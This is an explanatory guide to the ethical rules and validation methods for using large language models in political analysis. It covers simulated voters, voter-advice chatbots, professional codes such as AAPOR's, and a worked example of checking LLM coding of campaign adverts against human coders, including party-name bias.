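# Ethical Guidelines for Using AI in Political Analysis

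## What AI political analysis is and where its rules come from

AI political analysis is the use of artificial intelligence to describe, measure, rate or predict anything about parties, candidates, campaigns, voters or elections. The term does not cover campaign adverts or deepfakes made with AI. Pollsters, political scientists, newsrooms and campaigns do this work, and people also use AI this way when they ask a chatbot which party is closest to their views. Most of this work now relies on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write replies to instructions. The rules for it range from laws that courts can enforce to principles with no means of enforcement.

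### Five uses

Coding political texts has the longest history. It means sorting or scoring speeches, manifestos and posts by written rules, and researchers automated parts of it years before LLMs existed. *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026) used several LLMs to score the environmental positions in party manifestos from the 2024 European elections.

To simulate voters, a company asks an AI system to predict how people would answer a survey question, instead of interviewing them, and reports the predictions as opinion. Pollsters call this silicon sampling. The Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, does not use it, according to *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026), which summarises an interview with Pew vice president Courtney Kennedy.

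Rating candidates or debates is the use most likely to make headlines. A newsroom might paste a debate transcript into a chatbot and ask it to score each speaker out of ten. In forecasting, an analyst might supply recent polls and economic figures and ask how many seats each party will probably win. *LLMs4All* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a review of LLMs across academic disciplines, puts forecasting and opinion simulation in one category. The two overlap, since a forecaster can ask simulated voters how they will vote.

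Answering voters' questions is the use that reaches the public directly. Before Germany's 2025 federal election, voters could put questions to Wahl.Chat, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and wrote its answers from passages it looked up in party manifestos, according to *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025). It appeared beside a much older kind of tool, the voting advice application, a website that compares a user's answers on policy statements with party positions. The German one, Wahl-O-Mat, dates from 2002. Such applications are a regular part of elections in many countries and reach a large share of voters in most European countries, according to *A normative set of criteria to increase political competence*, a paper on how to judge them.

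*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that Jonathan Nagler, a political scientist at New York University, found that political questions made up between 5 and 18 percent of chatbot queries in the datasets he examined. Users mostly asked for facts, such as the date of an election, and far less often asked whom to vote for. Only 8 percent of US adults told Pew that they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election.

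### How an LLM produces an answer

An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it predicts the next token in a huge number of passages, and its internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, are adjusted to improve the predictions. Developers then train it further on examples of particular tasks. When a user enters a prompt (the instruction and any accompanying material), the program calculates a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. This process does not check whether the text is true. Some products add a search step, as Wahl.Chat did, but the program still writes the answer one token at a time.

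The program usually picks tokens partly by chance. Suppose an analyst asks whether a speech supports a tax rise, and the model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.4. If the program picks in proportion to those numbers, two runs will give different answers 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The usual remedy is to set the "temperature" to zero, so that the program always picks the most probable token.

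Even that does not guarantee the same answer twice. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traced the remaining variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles requests in batches whose size depends on how many other people are using the service, and batch size changes the order of the additions. The resulting differences are tiny. They will not change an answer that the model strongly favors, but they can when two answers are almost equally likely. In political coding, those close cases are the ambiguous speeches that people argue about.

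The wording of a prompt matters because the program calculates its probabilities from that text, so phrasing the same question differently gives it a different starting point.

The model version, meaning the exact release, also matters. Companies update their models, sometimes without notice and often under the same name. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o had three dated versions and that the default could change with each release. It also cites a test of identifying prime numbers in which performance varied by up to 60 percent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Anyone can check whether a number is prime, but few readers would notice if the scores a chatbot gives politicians shifted in a similar way.

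When scholars run a regression on speeches coded by AI, errors in the coding can carry over into the results. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, warn that the choice of AI model can change the statistical results. They call a finding robust if it holds when researchers switch to a different but equally reasonable model, version or prompt.

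### Who writes the rules, and what happens to those who break them

Legislators write the binding law. The European Union has the AI Act, and Brazil bans chatbots from recommending candidates. The United States has no federal law on AI in elections, so Lia Merivaki, a political scientist quoted by Bode and Groome, urged state and local governments to act. Even where a law exists, it may require little. Stockinger, Maas and colleagues (2024) judged in *Trustworthiness of voting advice applications in Europe* that these applications would probably count as low-risk under the AI Act, with light transparency duties at most.

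Professional associations write codes that bind their members and let others complain. The most detailed one for this subject is the *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR). AAPOR's members amended it in June 2026 to cover AI, including a duty to disclose its use. If AAPOR's Executive Council approves a formal investigation of a study, the researcher must provide enough detail for a colleague to evaluate it professionally. The ICC/ESOMAR international code for market and opinion research also has articles on publishing findings and on compliance. Such codes have limited reach. AAPOR expects all survey researchers to follow its code, but only its members pledge to do so, and a chatbot company or an anonymous forecaster on social media can ignore it.

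Voluntary principles have a wider audience but cannot be enforced. In 2019, the European Commission's expert group on AI published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, with seven requirements ranging from human oversight to accountability. When Stockinger and colleagues assessed several European voting advice applications against them, the tools scored low on most of the requirements but faced no penalty for it.

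Some proposals mix the types. Before the 2025 midterm elections in the Philippines, the election commission, Comelec, asked legislators to ban AI and deepfakes in elections. The citizens' election-monitoring group Namfrel objected that a ban could infringe free speech, that the technology would change faster than the rules and that Comelec lacked the expertise to enforce them. It proposed a code of conduct based on transparency, human rights, accountability, truthfulness, fairness and oversight by Comelec. But the code's accountability principle includes legal liabilities and penalties for candidates, parties and advertising firms, which would still have required a law.

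Newsrooms and AI companies make rules for themselves, and these can matter more in practice because the organizations that write them also control the tool. Nordic broadcasters decide which parties appear in their voting advice applications. The Norwegian and Swedish public broadcasters have included only parties already in parliament, according to Tikkala (2024), in *The Nordic Theory of Voting Advice Applications*, a study by a Finnish political reporter. Several AI companies have limited what their models will do when a user asks for a voting recommendation. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) describes the common approach as "soft censorship", in which developers discourage certain answers without blocking them, and the results vary between models and providers. A company can change this setting for every user at once, which no professional association can do.

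Election authorities and parliaments write rules for others while using AI themselves. International IDEA's *The ethical conundrum of electoral AI #3* describes a workshop in Tirana where officials from Balkan and Eastern European election authorities generally rated their own knowledge of AI as low. Some were already using it to monitor social media and answer voters' questions about election procedure.

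### Errors that readers cannot see

Much of what these rule-makers ask for reflects a worry that the analysis may be wrong in ways its readers cannot detect. If a newsroom reports only that "AI gave the challenger 7 out of 10", readers cannot see the prompt, the model version, the number of runs or whether some runs gave a 5. LLM errors also read as smoothly as correct answers, and they affect some groups more than others. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, an AAPOR task force report (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), warns that AI systems that summarise or code survey answers may misrepresent the views of marginalised groups.

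Outsiders can count a chatbot's mistakes on questions that have a correct answer. Kevin Greene, a researcher at Princeton University, checked chatbot answers about who may vote and when, where and how to do it. He found that most of the chatbots were accurate about 92 to 95 percent of the time, with lower accuracy in Spanish than in English or Chinese. Outsiders cannot count mistakes this way when the question is which party suits a given voter, because it has no agreed answer.

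Small design choices can determine the result without anyone noticing. For example, a voter might rate four statements on a five-point scale on a website that recommends the party with the closest answers. Party A is one point away from the voter on every statement, while Party B agrees exactly on three and is three points away on the fourth. If the website adds up the differences, A scores 4 and B scores 3, so it recommends B. If it squares each difference first, A scores 4 and B scores 9, so it recommends A. Both methods are defensible. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (Berdoz et al.) found that changing settings such as the matching method could shift how often a tool recommended a party by up to 105 percent, and that cherry-picking the questions could raise that frequency by more than 261 percent.

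Tikkala reports that before Finland's 2019 election, the newspaper *Helsingin Sanomat* ran a tool whose formula rewarded parties for uniform answers among their candidates. A small party had its candidates give identical answers, and the newspaper had to change the formula after launch. The newspaper could inspect and repair that formula, but an LLM that answers a voter in conversation has no comparable formula.

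### Assessments that change the vote

The other worry is that a published assessment may change the vote it describes. Most of the evidence so far comes from voting advice applications that don't use AI, so applying it to chatbots is an inference, though a reasonable one. Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues ran two experiments during the 2024 general election in the United Kingdom, one in a survey panel and one inside a real application. The advice shifted preferences toward the parties it recommended and affected vote choices. Tikkala cites Danish research in which 16 percent of users whose result did not match their party changed their voting intention, an estimated 175,000 people. Tikkala also cites work that found no effect on turnout or vote choice, so the size of the influence is not settled.

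Influencing voters is not wrong in itself. Newspapers endorse candidates, and voting advice applications exist to inform a choice. The objection is stronger against work presented as pure measurement. If a simulated poll shows a candidate hopelessly behind and the candidate's supporters stay at home because of it, publishing the poll has helped to produce the result that then appears to confirm it. The objection also grows with the risk of hidden error, because a wrong score could decide a close seat if thousands of undecided voters follow it.

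### What a ban would cost

Despite both worries, AI makes analysis cheaper and opens it to people who could never afford it. Coding thousands of speeches used to require a team of trained assistants. Rothschild and colleagues find that in some labelling tasks LLMs approach or match human performance while substantially cutting cost and delay. Ye and colleagues add that people outside computer science can use the models without technical training or large sets of labelled examples. A local newspaper or a small party could now examine a rival's record as only national organisations once could.

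Voters could benefit too. In the 2023 Finnish election, 485 candidates stood in the Uusimaa district alone, and 57 percent of the country's voters used at least one voting advice application. A chatbot could answer follow-up questions that a fixed questionnaire cannot. But the benefit may not reach those who need it most. Veikko Isotalo, a researcher Tikkala interviewed, observed that people with little political knowledge often do not know what to ask. Some of the saving is also lost because the task force wants humans to validate AI output, which takes paid time. Still, a guideline so demanding that only large organisations can comply would lose much of the technology's benefit.

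### Precedents from before LLMs

Pollsters faced a version of the hidden-error problem long ago, because readers cannot repeat a poll, and they responded with disclosure rules. Research Live's *Poll transparency top priority in AAPOR code revision* describes one early tightening of these rules, which required pollsters to state who paid for a survey, what incentives respondents received, how much of the population the sampling list covered and how they produced the weights. For online panels, they also had to explain how they recruited members. These disclosures help other researchers recognise a cheap or badly sampled poll, though the rules don't forbid one. AAPOR (2021) revised the code again that April, nineteen months before the public release of ChatGPT, and the 2026 amendments extend the same approach to AI.

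The closest precedent for rules on chatbots that advise voters is the Lausanne Declaration on Voting Advice Applications. Some 30 political scientists met in Lausanne in May 2013, according to *Quality Standards of Voting Advice Applications* by Marschall, Fivaz and colleagues, and the text appeared the next year in the book *Matching voters with parties and candidates* (2014). It set minimum standards for everyone who makes such tools. Its main articles, quoted in *A normative set of criteria to increase political competence*, say that makers should take care that the design does not systematically favour a party or candidate (4.2). Ideally, they should also tell users that the tool assumes agreement on issues measures closeness to a party (5.1). Many voters would dispute that assumption, since people also vote on leadership or loyalty. The matching algorithm "should be documented and clearly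 explained to users" (5.4).

Tikkala found that Nordic newsrooms have largely kept to these standards. Most add up the plain differences between answers, as in the first calculation above, because they can explain that method to their audience. *Helsingin Sanomat* and the Norwegian broadcaster NRK use more elaborate methods and have published their source code.

Article 5.4 of the declaration is hard to apply to LLMs. Even developers often cannot explain why an LLM gave a particular answer, which International IDEA calls the black box problem, so a chatbot's maker can describe the prompt and the sources but cannot set out the matching rule, as the article requires. Marschall and Garzia, who edited the 2014 book, are among the scholars who now consider the declaration largely outdated, partly because of AI and chatbots. The ban on systematic favouritism is easier to apply, because outsiders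 can test a chatbot by asking it the same questions many times and counting which parties it recommends.

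## Deciding which tasks to give to AI

Before choosing a model or writing a prompt, an analyst has to decide which tasks to give to AI. In May 2026, the AAPOR task force published a scheme for sorting these tasks. The task force wrote it for survey researchers, but most of it also applies to speeches, debates and voter chatbots.

### Five roles and their risks

Rothschild and colleagues sort uses of AI by the role it plays and rate each role for risk and how common it already is in survey research.

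| Role | What the AI does | A political example | Risk | Current use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | Helps to draft, edit or translate questions | Suggesting neutral wording for a question on immigration | Manageable | High |
| Briefer | Summarises findings or answers questions about them | Turning poll tables into a press summary | Manageable | Medium |
| Analyst | Transcribes, cleans, codes or models data | Sorting thousands of speeches by topic | High | High |
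| Data collector | Asks the questions (interviewer) or answers them (respondent) | Phoning voters, or simulating them | High | Medium |
| Whole workflow | Runs several stages with no clear boundary between them | Writing a questionnaire, interviewing voters and reporting the result | Very high | Low |

The ratings depend mainly on whether a person can inspect what the AI produced. An expert can read all of a draft questionnaire before any voter sees it. When an AI system interviews two thousand voters and makes up follow-up questions as it goes, nobody can realistically read every conversation, and the published percentages don't show that some went wrong. Simulated respondents leave even less to inspect, because no interview took place. The task force considers simulating respondents the riskiest of the core tasks.

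Risk also varies within a role. An AI interviewer that only switches between text and voice adds little risk. One that paraphrases questions adds more, and one that writes its own questions adds a great deal. Cleaning data is fairly safe, but coding open-ended answers is riskier because it directly shapes the findings. The task force observes that researchers objected to simulated respondents at once but adopted AI coding tools quickly and with little scrutiny.

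Some political uses don't fit the scheme well. The task force classes a system that answers questions about survey findings as a briefer, with manageable risk. But a chatbot such as Wahl.Chat writes a new answer for each voter in private, and no editor reads it first, so by the task force's reasoning it belongs nearer to the AI interviewer. Scoring a debate is closest to the analyst's work. Anyone can read the transcript, but the reasons for a score of 7 aren't in it.

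### Four tests of any use

Whatever the AI's role, Rothschild and colleagues want researchers to test it on the exact task they have in mind, since good results on one task are weak evidence of good results on another. They set no universal pass mark. Researchers should choose their own measures and thresholds before they start, so that they don't lower their standards after seeing a mediocre result.

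Validity is whether the AI does the intended task and not one that resembles it. *Poli-Bias* (2026) used two LLMs as judges to score pairs of AI answers about international conflicts. The researchers also hid the country names, in case the judges were reacting to those instead of to the answers. One judge's scores hardly changed. They matched the originals at 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.99 when the researchers reran the scoring without changes. Validity failed in a 2024 experiment by Taubenfeld and colleagues, described in *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026). AI agents assigned to opposing camps in simulated political debates still drifted toward the model's default norms, so the transcripts were better evidence about the model than about partisan argument.

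Performance is how well the AI does the task. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used data from volunteers who chose between pairs of policies from the Lula and Bolsonaro programmes in Brazil's 2022 election. After training on some of each person's choices, LLMs predicted the rest more accurately than a rule that assumed everyone sided with their own camp's candidate. But when another team simulated Germany's 2017 vote with ChatGPT 3.5, the results were tilted toward the Greens and the Left. Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, so current models may perform differently.

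A result passes the sensitivity test if it is robust in Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's sense and holds after small changes to the data. The two judges in *Poli-Bias* led to the same statistical conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons. *Synthetic Voters Aren’t Voters* (2026), an opinion piece for campaign professionals, describes a failure in which researchers simulated answers to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and their results changed when they adjusted the prompt.

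A process is reliable if it gives the same substantive result when repeated. The 0.99 in *Poli-Bias* meets this standard. The American simulation failed on reliability too, because its results changed when the researchers repeated it after a model update. A newsroom that codes speeches every week can catch such changes by re-coding the same set of old speeches each time.

The task force says AI should be used for substantive analysis only when that use is valid and performs well enough. It also warns against making LLMs the main judges of LLM output, partly because they tend to prefer text written by other LLMs. *Poli-Bias* addressed this concern by having two people score 50 of the pairs without seeing the LLM judges' assessments.

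### CRAFT and the people who answer for the work

The task force mostly examines the AI's output. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models in policymaking* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) puts more weight on the people using the AI. CRAFT stands for control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency, and the principles apply from collecting information to drafting the final policy.

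Suppose a party's policy unit uses an LLM to summarise ten thousand public comments on a housing plan. Control means that the unit itself chooses the model and its input data, and keeps staff who could do the job without it. Rigour means that someone checks the summary against the comments. Accountability means that a named person answers for each decision the summary informed. Fairness means that the unit asks whose comments the model probably represents badly, perhaps those written in a minority language, and looks for those people's views elsewhere. Transparency means that the unit discloses its use of AI, in more detail if the AI shaped the substance than if it tidied the grammar.

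Fourie and colleagues add that accountability is possible only where control and rigour are already in place. A politician cannot sensibly answer for a summary that nobody checked. CRAFT's weakness is that it has no thresholds. It treats deciding whether to use an LLM at all as part of control, but gives little help with that decision.

### When a party may simulate a focus group

*Fake Plastic Voters* gives much more specific guidance on focus groups, in which a small set of people discuss a topic while a researcher observes. Parties use them for two different purposes. One is to learn how voters form and defend their views by talking to each other. For this purpose, Novelli and colleagues require real people even when the stakes are low, though AI may help to prepare the questions and analyse the discussion. Simulated participants tend to be agreeable, drift out of character and leave out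 minority views, which removes much of what the party wanted to observe.

The other purpose is to choose between options, such as campaign messages. Here the authors allow simulation, on conditions that tighten as a mistake becomes more costly:

- For internal learning only, characters invented by a prompt are acceptable, as are simulated voters built from data about real ones.
- For real decisions with limited and reversible effects, the simulation needs a basis in data, and preferably a round of correction by real people.
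- For paid advertising or voter targeting, correction by real people is the minimum, and the party must also test the message in live groups or experiments before using it.

In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Novelli told Karpas (2026) that a party deciding whether to enter an alliance is a clear example of excessive risk.

The paper describes an invented campaign that tests three messages. In simulation, message A draws the most engagement and message C very little. Live groups then raise doubts about A that differ from those in the simulation, and respond most strongly to B, so the party picks B. It uses simulation again to rehearse attacks on B, finds a weakness on cost, rewrites the message and tries it on a final live group. The example is an illustration, not evidence of accuracy. It is also stricter than the paper's grid, under which a well-grounded simulation would have been enough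 at the point where the party brings in live groups.

They rule out simulating another party's voters to design attacks on it, tuning messages to keep targeted groups from voting, and refining disinformation. They also worry about "results shopping", in which a faction reruns the simulation until it gets the answer it wanted. To prevent this, they propose that one team commission the work and another interpret it.

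### One slogan under the three frameworks

A party with ten slogans might ask a model to simulate the responses of 500 swing voters. Rothschild and colleagues would class this as using AI as a respondent. They could accept it as clearly labelled exploratory work, but would want evidence of validity and performance, ideally including some real respondents in the same study, before the party acted on the results. They would also forbid the party to call it a poll. Fourie and colleagues wrote for policymakers, so their principles apply only by analogy. They would ask who checked the result against real voters, which swing voters the model represents badly and who is responsible for the decision. Novelli and colleagues would let the party use the model in-house to narrow the ten slogans to three, but would insist on testing with real voters before the party used the winner in public.

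So all three would probably permit the in-house shortlist. They would disagree about using a simulation to find out why swing voters left the party. A future simulation might pass the task force's tests. *Fake Plastic Voters* rejects that possibility, and its argument is stronger, because the only way to check a simulated conversation is to hold the real one, after which the party hardly needs the simulation.

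Even the shortlist deserves caution. In Ipsos' *Marginal Moments*, an experiment during the 2024 British general election, four of five AI personas changed which party they preferred after reading statements from local candidates. Real voters are unlikely to switch so easily, and a slogan test could have the same problem because it also shows personas a short persuasive text. Ipsos concluded that such personas are most useful for early creative work.

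### Four questions before starting

The frameworks overlap enough to produce a short list of questions. An analyst should answer them in writing before starting work, when it is still easy to stop.

1. Who will see the output? Stop if the public will receive it as evidence of what voters think and no voter has taken part. "Only us" is a weaker answer than it sounds, since parties have been known to leak focus-group findings to win internal arguments.
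2. What happens if it is wrong? Stop if the mistake could not be put right before people vote, or before the party commits itself, and nothing but the model supports the finding.
3. Can a person check it? Stop if nobody can compare a sample with the original texts or with real people's answers. Checking also takes time. A reviewer with one eight-hour day and 5,000 coded speeches has under six seconds for each, but could read a random 160 for three minutes apiece. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that approving every item turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high.
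4. Who answers for it? Stop if the answer is the vendor, the model or "the team". Stop also if the named person does not understand the system or has no power to change it.

A project that gets through these questions still has to pass the four tests.

### Should AI only ever assist?

Much of this guidance assumes that AI should support human judgement and never replace it. One reason is responsibility, since a voter can usefully demand an explanation from an editor but not from a model. Another is the loss of skill. Novelli and colleagues draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on automation, which found that unused skills decay and are then missing in the rare cases where people must step in. A party that simulates its voters for several elections may no longer have anyone who can run a good focus group. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaign technology at Syracuse University, told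 Karpas she worries that if politicians learn from AI what the public thinks and repeat it back, public debate will rest on something artificial.

The usual reply is that human judges are also biased and inconsistent, and the evidence for this is strong. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) independently coded the same 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, using identical instructions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric, where any two of them gave the same yes-or-no answer only 53 percent of the time. Recent LLMs agreed with the three coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another. The coders had not trained together, so a practised team would do better, but a television pundit scoring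 a debate has no written rules to follow.

Bias is harder to compare between people and AI. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025) cites research finding that people vary widely in how they label texts, while LLM output often leans uniformly in one direction, such as to the left. When a panel of people disagrees, readers can at least see that the case is contested, whereas a single model can apply the same slant to every speech it codes. Adding more models helps only partly, because models trained on overlapping texts can share a bias, as *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) points out. But an analyst can check a model for partisan bias by running it a thousand times with the party names swapped, which would be impractical with a person.

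Having a person work with the AI does not reliably improve the result. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of vague "human in the loop" claims, cites a review of over a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them hurt performance where the AI alone was better than the people, and helped where the AI was not better. One likely cause of the losses is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as relying too heavily on automated output and discounting evidence against it.

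The rule that AI should only assist is sound for decisions but too restrictive for measurement. AI can do most of the work of marking which of 5,000 speeches mention taxes, provided that people define what counts as a mention, audit a random sample and settle the disputed cases. An editor should decide whether to publish a candidate's score the night before an election, however well the model performed.

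## Checking AI coding of political texts against human coders

Suppose a newsroom has transcripts of 5,000 campaign adverts from each of two parties and wants to know which party attacks its opponent more. An LLM labels 40 percent of party A's adverts and 30 percent of party B's as attacks. If the parties actually attack at almost the same rate and the gap comes from the model's mistakes, the newsroom can find this out only by having people code some of the adverts and comparing their labels with the model's.

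Many researchers do not check AI coding against human coders. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reviewed 93 papers on using LLMs to label texts in the social sciences. Of the 85 that recommended the practice, 48 did not address validating the model.

### Writing the codebook

The work starts with a codebook, the written categories and decision rules that both the coders and the model will follow. Here it has to define what counts as an attack. An advert that says the opponent voted to cut pensions could be an attack or a fair comparison of records. Another might spend 25 seconds on the candidate's plans and five on criticism. The codebook needs a rule for each kind of case, with examples, because coders will otherwise classify the same advert differently.

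Nakamura and colleagues measured how much a better codebook helps. In one of their 14 tasks, three coders decided whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics, and their agreement was only 0.27 out of a possible 1. The team then clarified the definitions, specified what to include and exclude, and added guidance for mixed cases. Agreement rose to 0.64, and several LLMs came to agree with the coders almost as well. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions, so a codebook that helps people may not help every model.

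Good agreement within a team can hide a poor codebook. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) discusses a codebook for statements about European Council summits, which coders sort by whether the speaker claims credit, shares it, shifts blame or just describes the outcome. The original coders reached agreement of 0.78 after several rounds of training, but independent coders who used the published codebook reached about 0.43. The trained team had probably settled hard cases in discussion without writing down the answers. Like the independent coders, an LLM has only the written rules.

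Tai and Li propose a way to find the gaps. A researcher runs the model on a pilot set of texts, looks for the categories with the most errors, and reads five to ten of the texts on which the model and the human label differ. Each disagreement has one of four explanations:

- The rule was clear and the model misapplied it.
- The human label was wrong or inconsistent.
- The codebook's wording was faulty.
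- The concept needs a decision that nobody has made yet.

Rewording a codebook entry is justified only when its wording is faulty. With a codebook on political violence in Pakistan, the model (Llama 3.3 70B) did worst on the catch-all category "Other" and found only 46 percent of government attacks on civilians. Tai and Li reworded the faulty entries in both codebooks, and the errors they had targeted became less common in texts they had not used for the revision. The newsroom should likewise use one set of adverts to fix its codebook and a fresh set to measure accuracy.

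The prompt should include the full codebook. Rothschild and colleagues suggest adding examples of typical and borderline cases, an instruction not to infer anything beyond the text, and a "needs human review" option for cases the rules do not settle. Category names also matter, since an LLM's output may reflect the usual meaning of a word like "attack" more than the definition in the prompt. Tai and Li test for this by replacing the names with codes such as L001 and running the model again.

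### Having people code a random sample

Next the newsroom draws its validation sample, the adverts that people will code. It must draw them at random from all 10,000 adverts, including those the model labelled as harmless. If the coders check only the adverts labelled as attacks, they will find the model's false alarms but none of the attacks it missed. Suppose the newsroom draws 690 adverts, 350 from party A and 340 from party B. At a minute per advert, two coders who each code the whole sample need 23 hours between them, compared with 333 hours for all 10,000 adverts.

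At least two people should code every advert in the sample, separately and without seeing the model's labels, which could sway them. With only one coder, nobody could tell that person's quirks from the content of the adverts. With two, the newsroom can measure inter-coder agreement, which is how often people who apply the same rules reach the same label. Most measures adjust for luck. Nakamura and colleagues use Krippendorff's alpha:

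alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The adjustment matters most when a category is rare. If two coders each mark 5 adverts in 100 as attacks, with no overlap, they agree on 90 of the 100. Two people who marked 5 percent of the adverts at random would disagree on about 9.5, so alpha is 1 − 10/9.5, or about −0.05. If each coder instead marks 29 adverts, and 24 of them are the same, they also agree on 90. Two people who marked 29 percent at random would disagree on about 41, so alpha is 0.76. By Krippendorff's convention, a value above 0.8 is satisfactory and one below 0.67 is poor.

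If agreement is poor, the newsroom should revisit the codebook before using the model. If agreement is good, the coders discuss the adverts they labelled differently, or ask a third person to decide, and the newsroom judges the model against the settled labels. The coders should also keep their original labels, because agreement after a discussion is not evidence that the rules were clear.

### Running the model and counting its mistakes

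The newsroom now runs the model on all 10,000 adverts, with the model version fixed, the temperature at zero and a new session for each advert so that one answer cannot affect the next. It then compares the model's labels with the coders' labels on their sample to see how the model went wrong.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts in the sample | 350 | 340 |
| Attacks, according to the coders | 100 | 100 |
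| Attacks that the model found | 90 | 90 |
| Non-attacks, according to the coders | 250 | 240 |
| Non-attacks that the model called attacks | 50 | 12 |
| Recall, or sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Precision | 0.64 | 0.88 |

Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of real attacks that the model found, which is 90 out of 100 for each party. It differs from the AAPOR task force's sensitivity test, which is about small changes to the set-up. Specificity is the share of non-attacks that the model did not label as attacks. Precision is the share of the model's "attack" labels that were right, which is 90 out of 140 for party A and 90 out of 102 for party B. Many papers combine precision and recall into F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. F1 is 0.75 for party A and 0.89 for party B.

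The model labelled 608 of 690 adverts correctly, or 88 percent, but it wrongly labelled one in five of party A's harmless adverts as attacks and only one in twenty of party B's. Someone who reported only the overall accuracy would miss this difference and have no reason to doubt the ten-point gap. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a study of bias in LLM labelling, found that such errors materially distort estimates of how common something is. It advises researchers to check the errors in each category against human-coded texts instead of relying on average accuracy. Researchers comparing parties also need to check each party separately.

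### How closely recent models match people

The evidence on recent models is fairly encouraging. The match Nakamura and colleagues found between LLMs and human coders held on both easy and hard tasks. On the seven tasks where the coders agreed most, their average agreement with each other was 0.61, and agreement between the coders and all but the oldest of the 13 models ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. On the seven harder tasks, agreement among the coders fell to 0.28, and the same models' agreement with them fell to between 0.29 and 0.44.

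Models also had more trouble with texts that divided the human coders. On the easier tasks, the models matched a coder's label about 89 percent of the time when the other two coders agreed, but only 66 percent of the time when those two disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules, and that a mismatch with a human label is not necessarily the model's error. The 165 online workers they recruited to code some of the texts agreed with the coders less often than the recent LLMs did.

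*Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) reported a similar result when LLMs labeled segments of American television news by how partisan they were. On a chance-adjusted scale that gives partial credit for near misses, agreement was 0.87 between LLM and human labels and 0.88 among the human annotators. The difference was well within what chance would produce.

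Results are less consistent across other tasks. Rothschild and colleagues cite a test in which the best of six LLMs came within one percentage point of human accuracy at sorting survey answers about the country's most important issue into 50 categories. They also cite a German study of why people take part in surveys, in which only an LLM with extra training on that task performed satisfactorily. In a third study, an LLM classed more Chinese social media posts about the war in Ukraine as neutral than people did, which would be a serious fault in a study of political tone.

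A method can also do well on one set of political texts and less well on another. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeats seven political science studies with newer systems, including one that scores each sentence of a document on a policy scale and averages the scores. On European Parliament speeches about coal subsidies, JEV, the paper's alternative to LLMs, scored 0.81 against judgments of whole speeches, where 1 is a perfect match, while the older GPT-4o had scored 0.93. The newsroom therefore can't rely on a validation result from someone else's project, even a recent one.

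### What a party's name does to a label

Party A's extra false alarms could come from its name. In 2018, Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer published an experiment with 200 statements on immigration from Austrian manifestos. They removed the party labels, gave each statement a random party name or none, and asked ten coders whether it was positive, negative or neutral about immigration. Coders rated statements more positively under the Greens' name and more negatively under the far-right Freedom Party's name. The names of the two centrist parties made no difference.

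Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, gave the same statements to four LLMs, with each party name in turn and with none. This time the centrist names shifted the labels too. The Freedom Party's name raised the probability of a "negative" label by 17 percentage points, and the Greens' name raised that of a "positive" label by 14. These estimates are cautious. Under a calculation closer to the one in the human experiment, the Greens' name raised the probability of a "positive" label by 46 points, compared with 22 for the human coders.

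The four models, from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 generations, are old, and the size of the effect may have changed. But its likely cause, that certain positions often appear next to a party's name in the training text, also applies to newer models. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) searched for partisanship inside Llama 3.1 8B, using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. Ranking the tweets along one direction in the model's internal numbers put a Republican and a Democratic tweet in the correct order about 94 percent of the time. When Tam strengthened or weakened that direction while the model was writing, the output shifted systematically.

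The simplest precaution is to replace the names of parties and candidates with placeholders before the model sees the adverts. But a promise of an "objective" immigration policy may mean one thing from the Greens and another from the Freedom Party, so a coder who knows the speaker may understand it better. The codebook should therefore state whether to consider the speaker's identity, and the coders and the model should get the same information. Even with placeholders, the remaining wording may reveal the party, as Tam's result suggests. The newsroom can measure the effect of the names by swapping them in a few hundred adverts and counting the labels that change.

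### Trying other prompts and models

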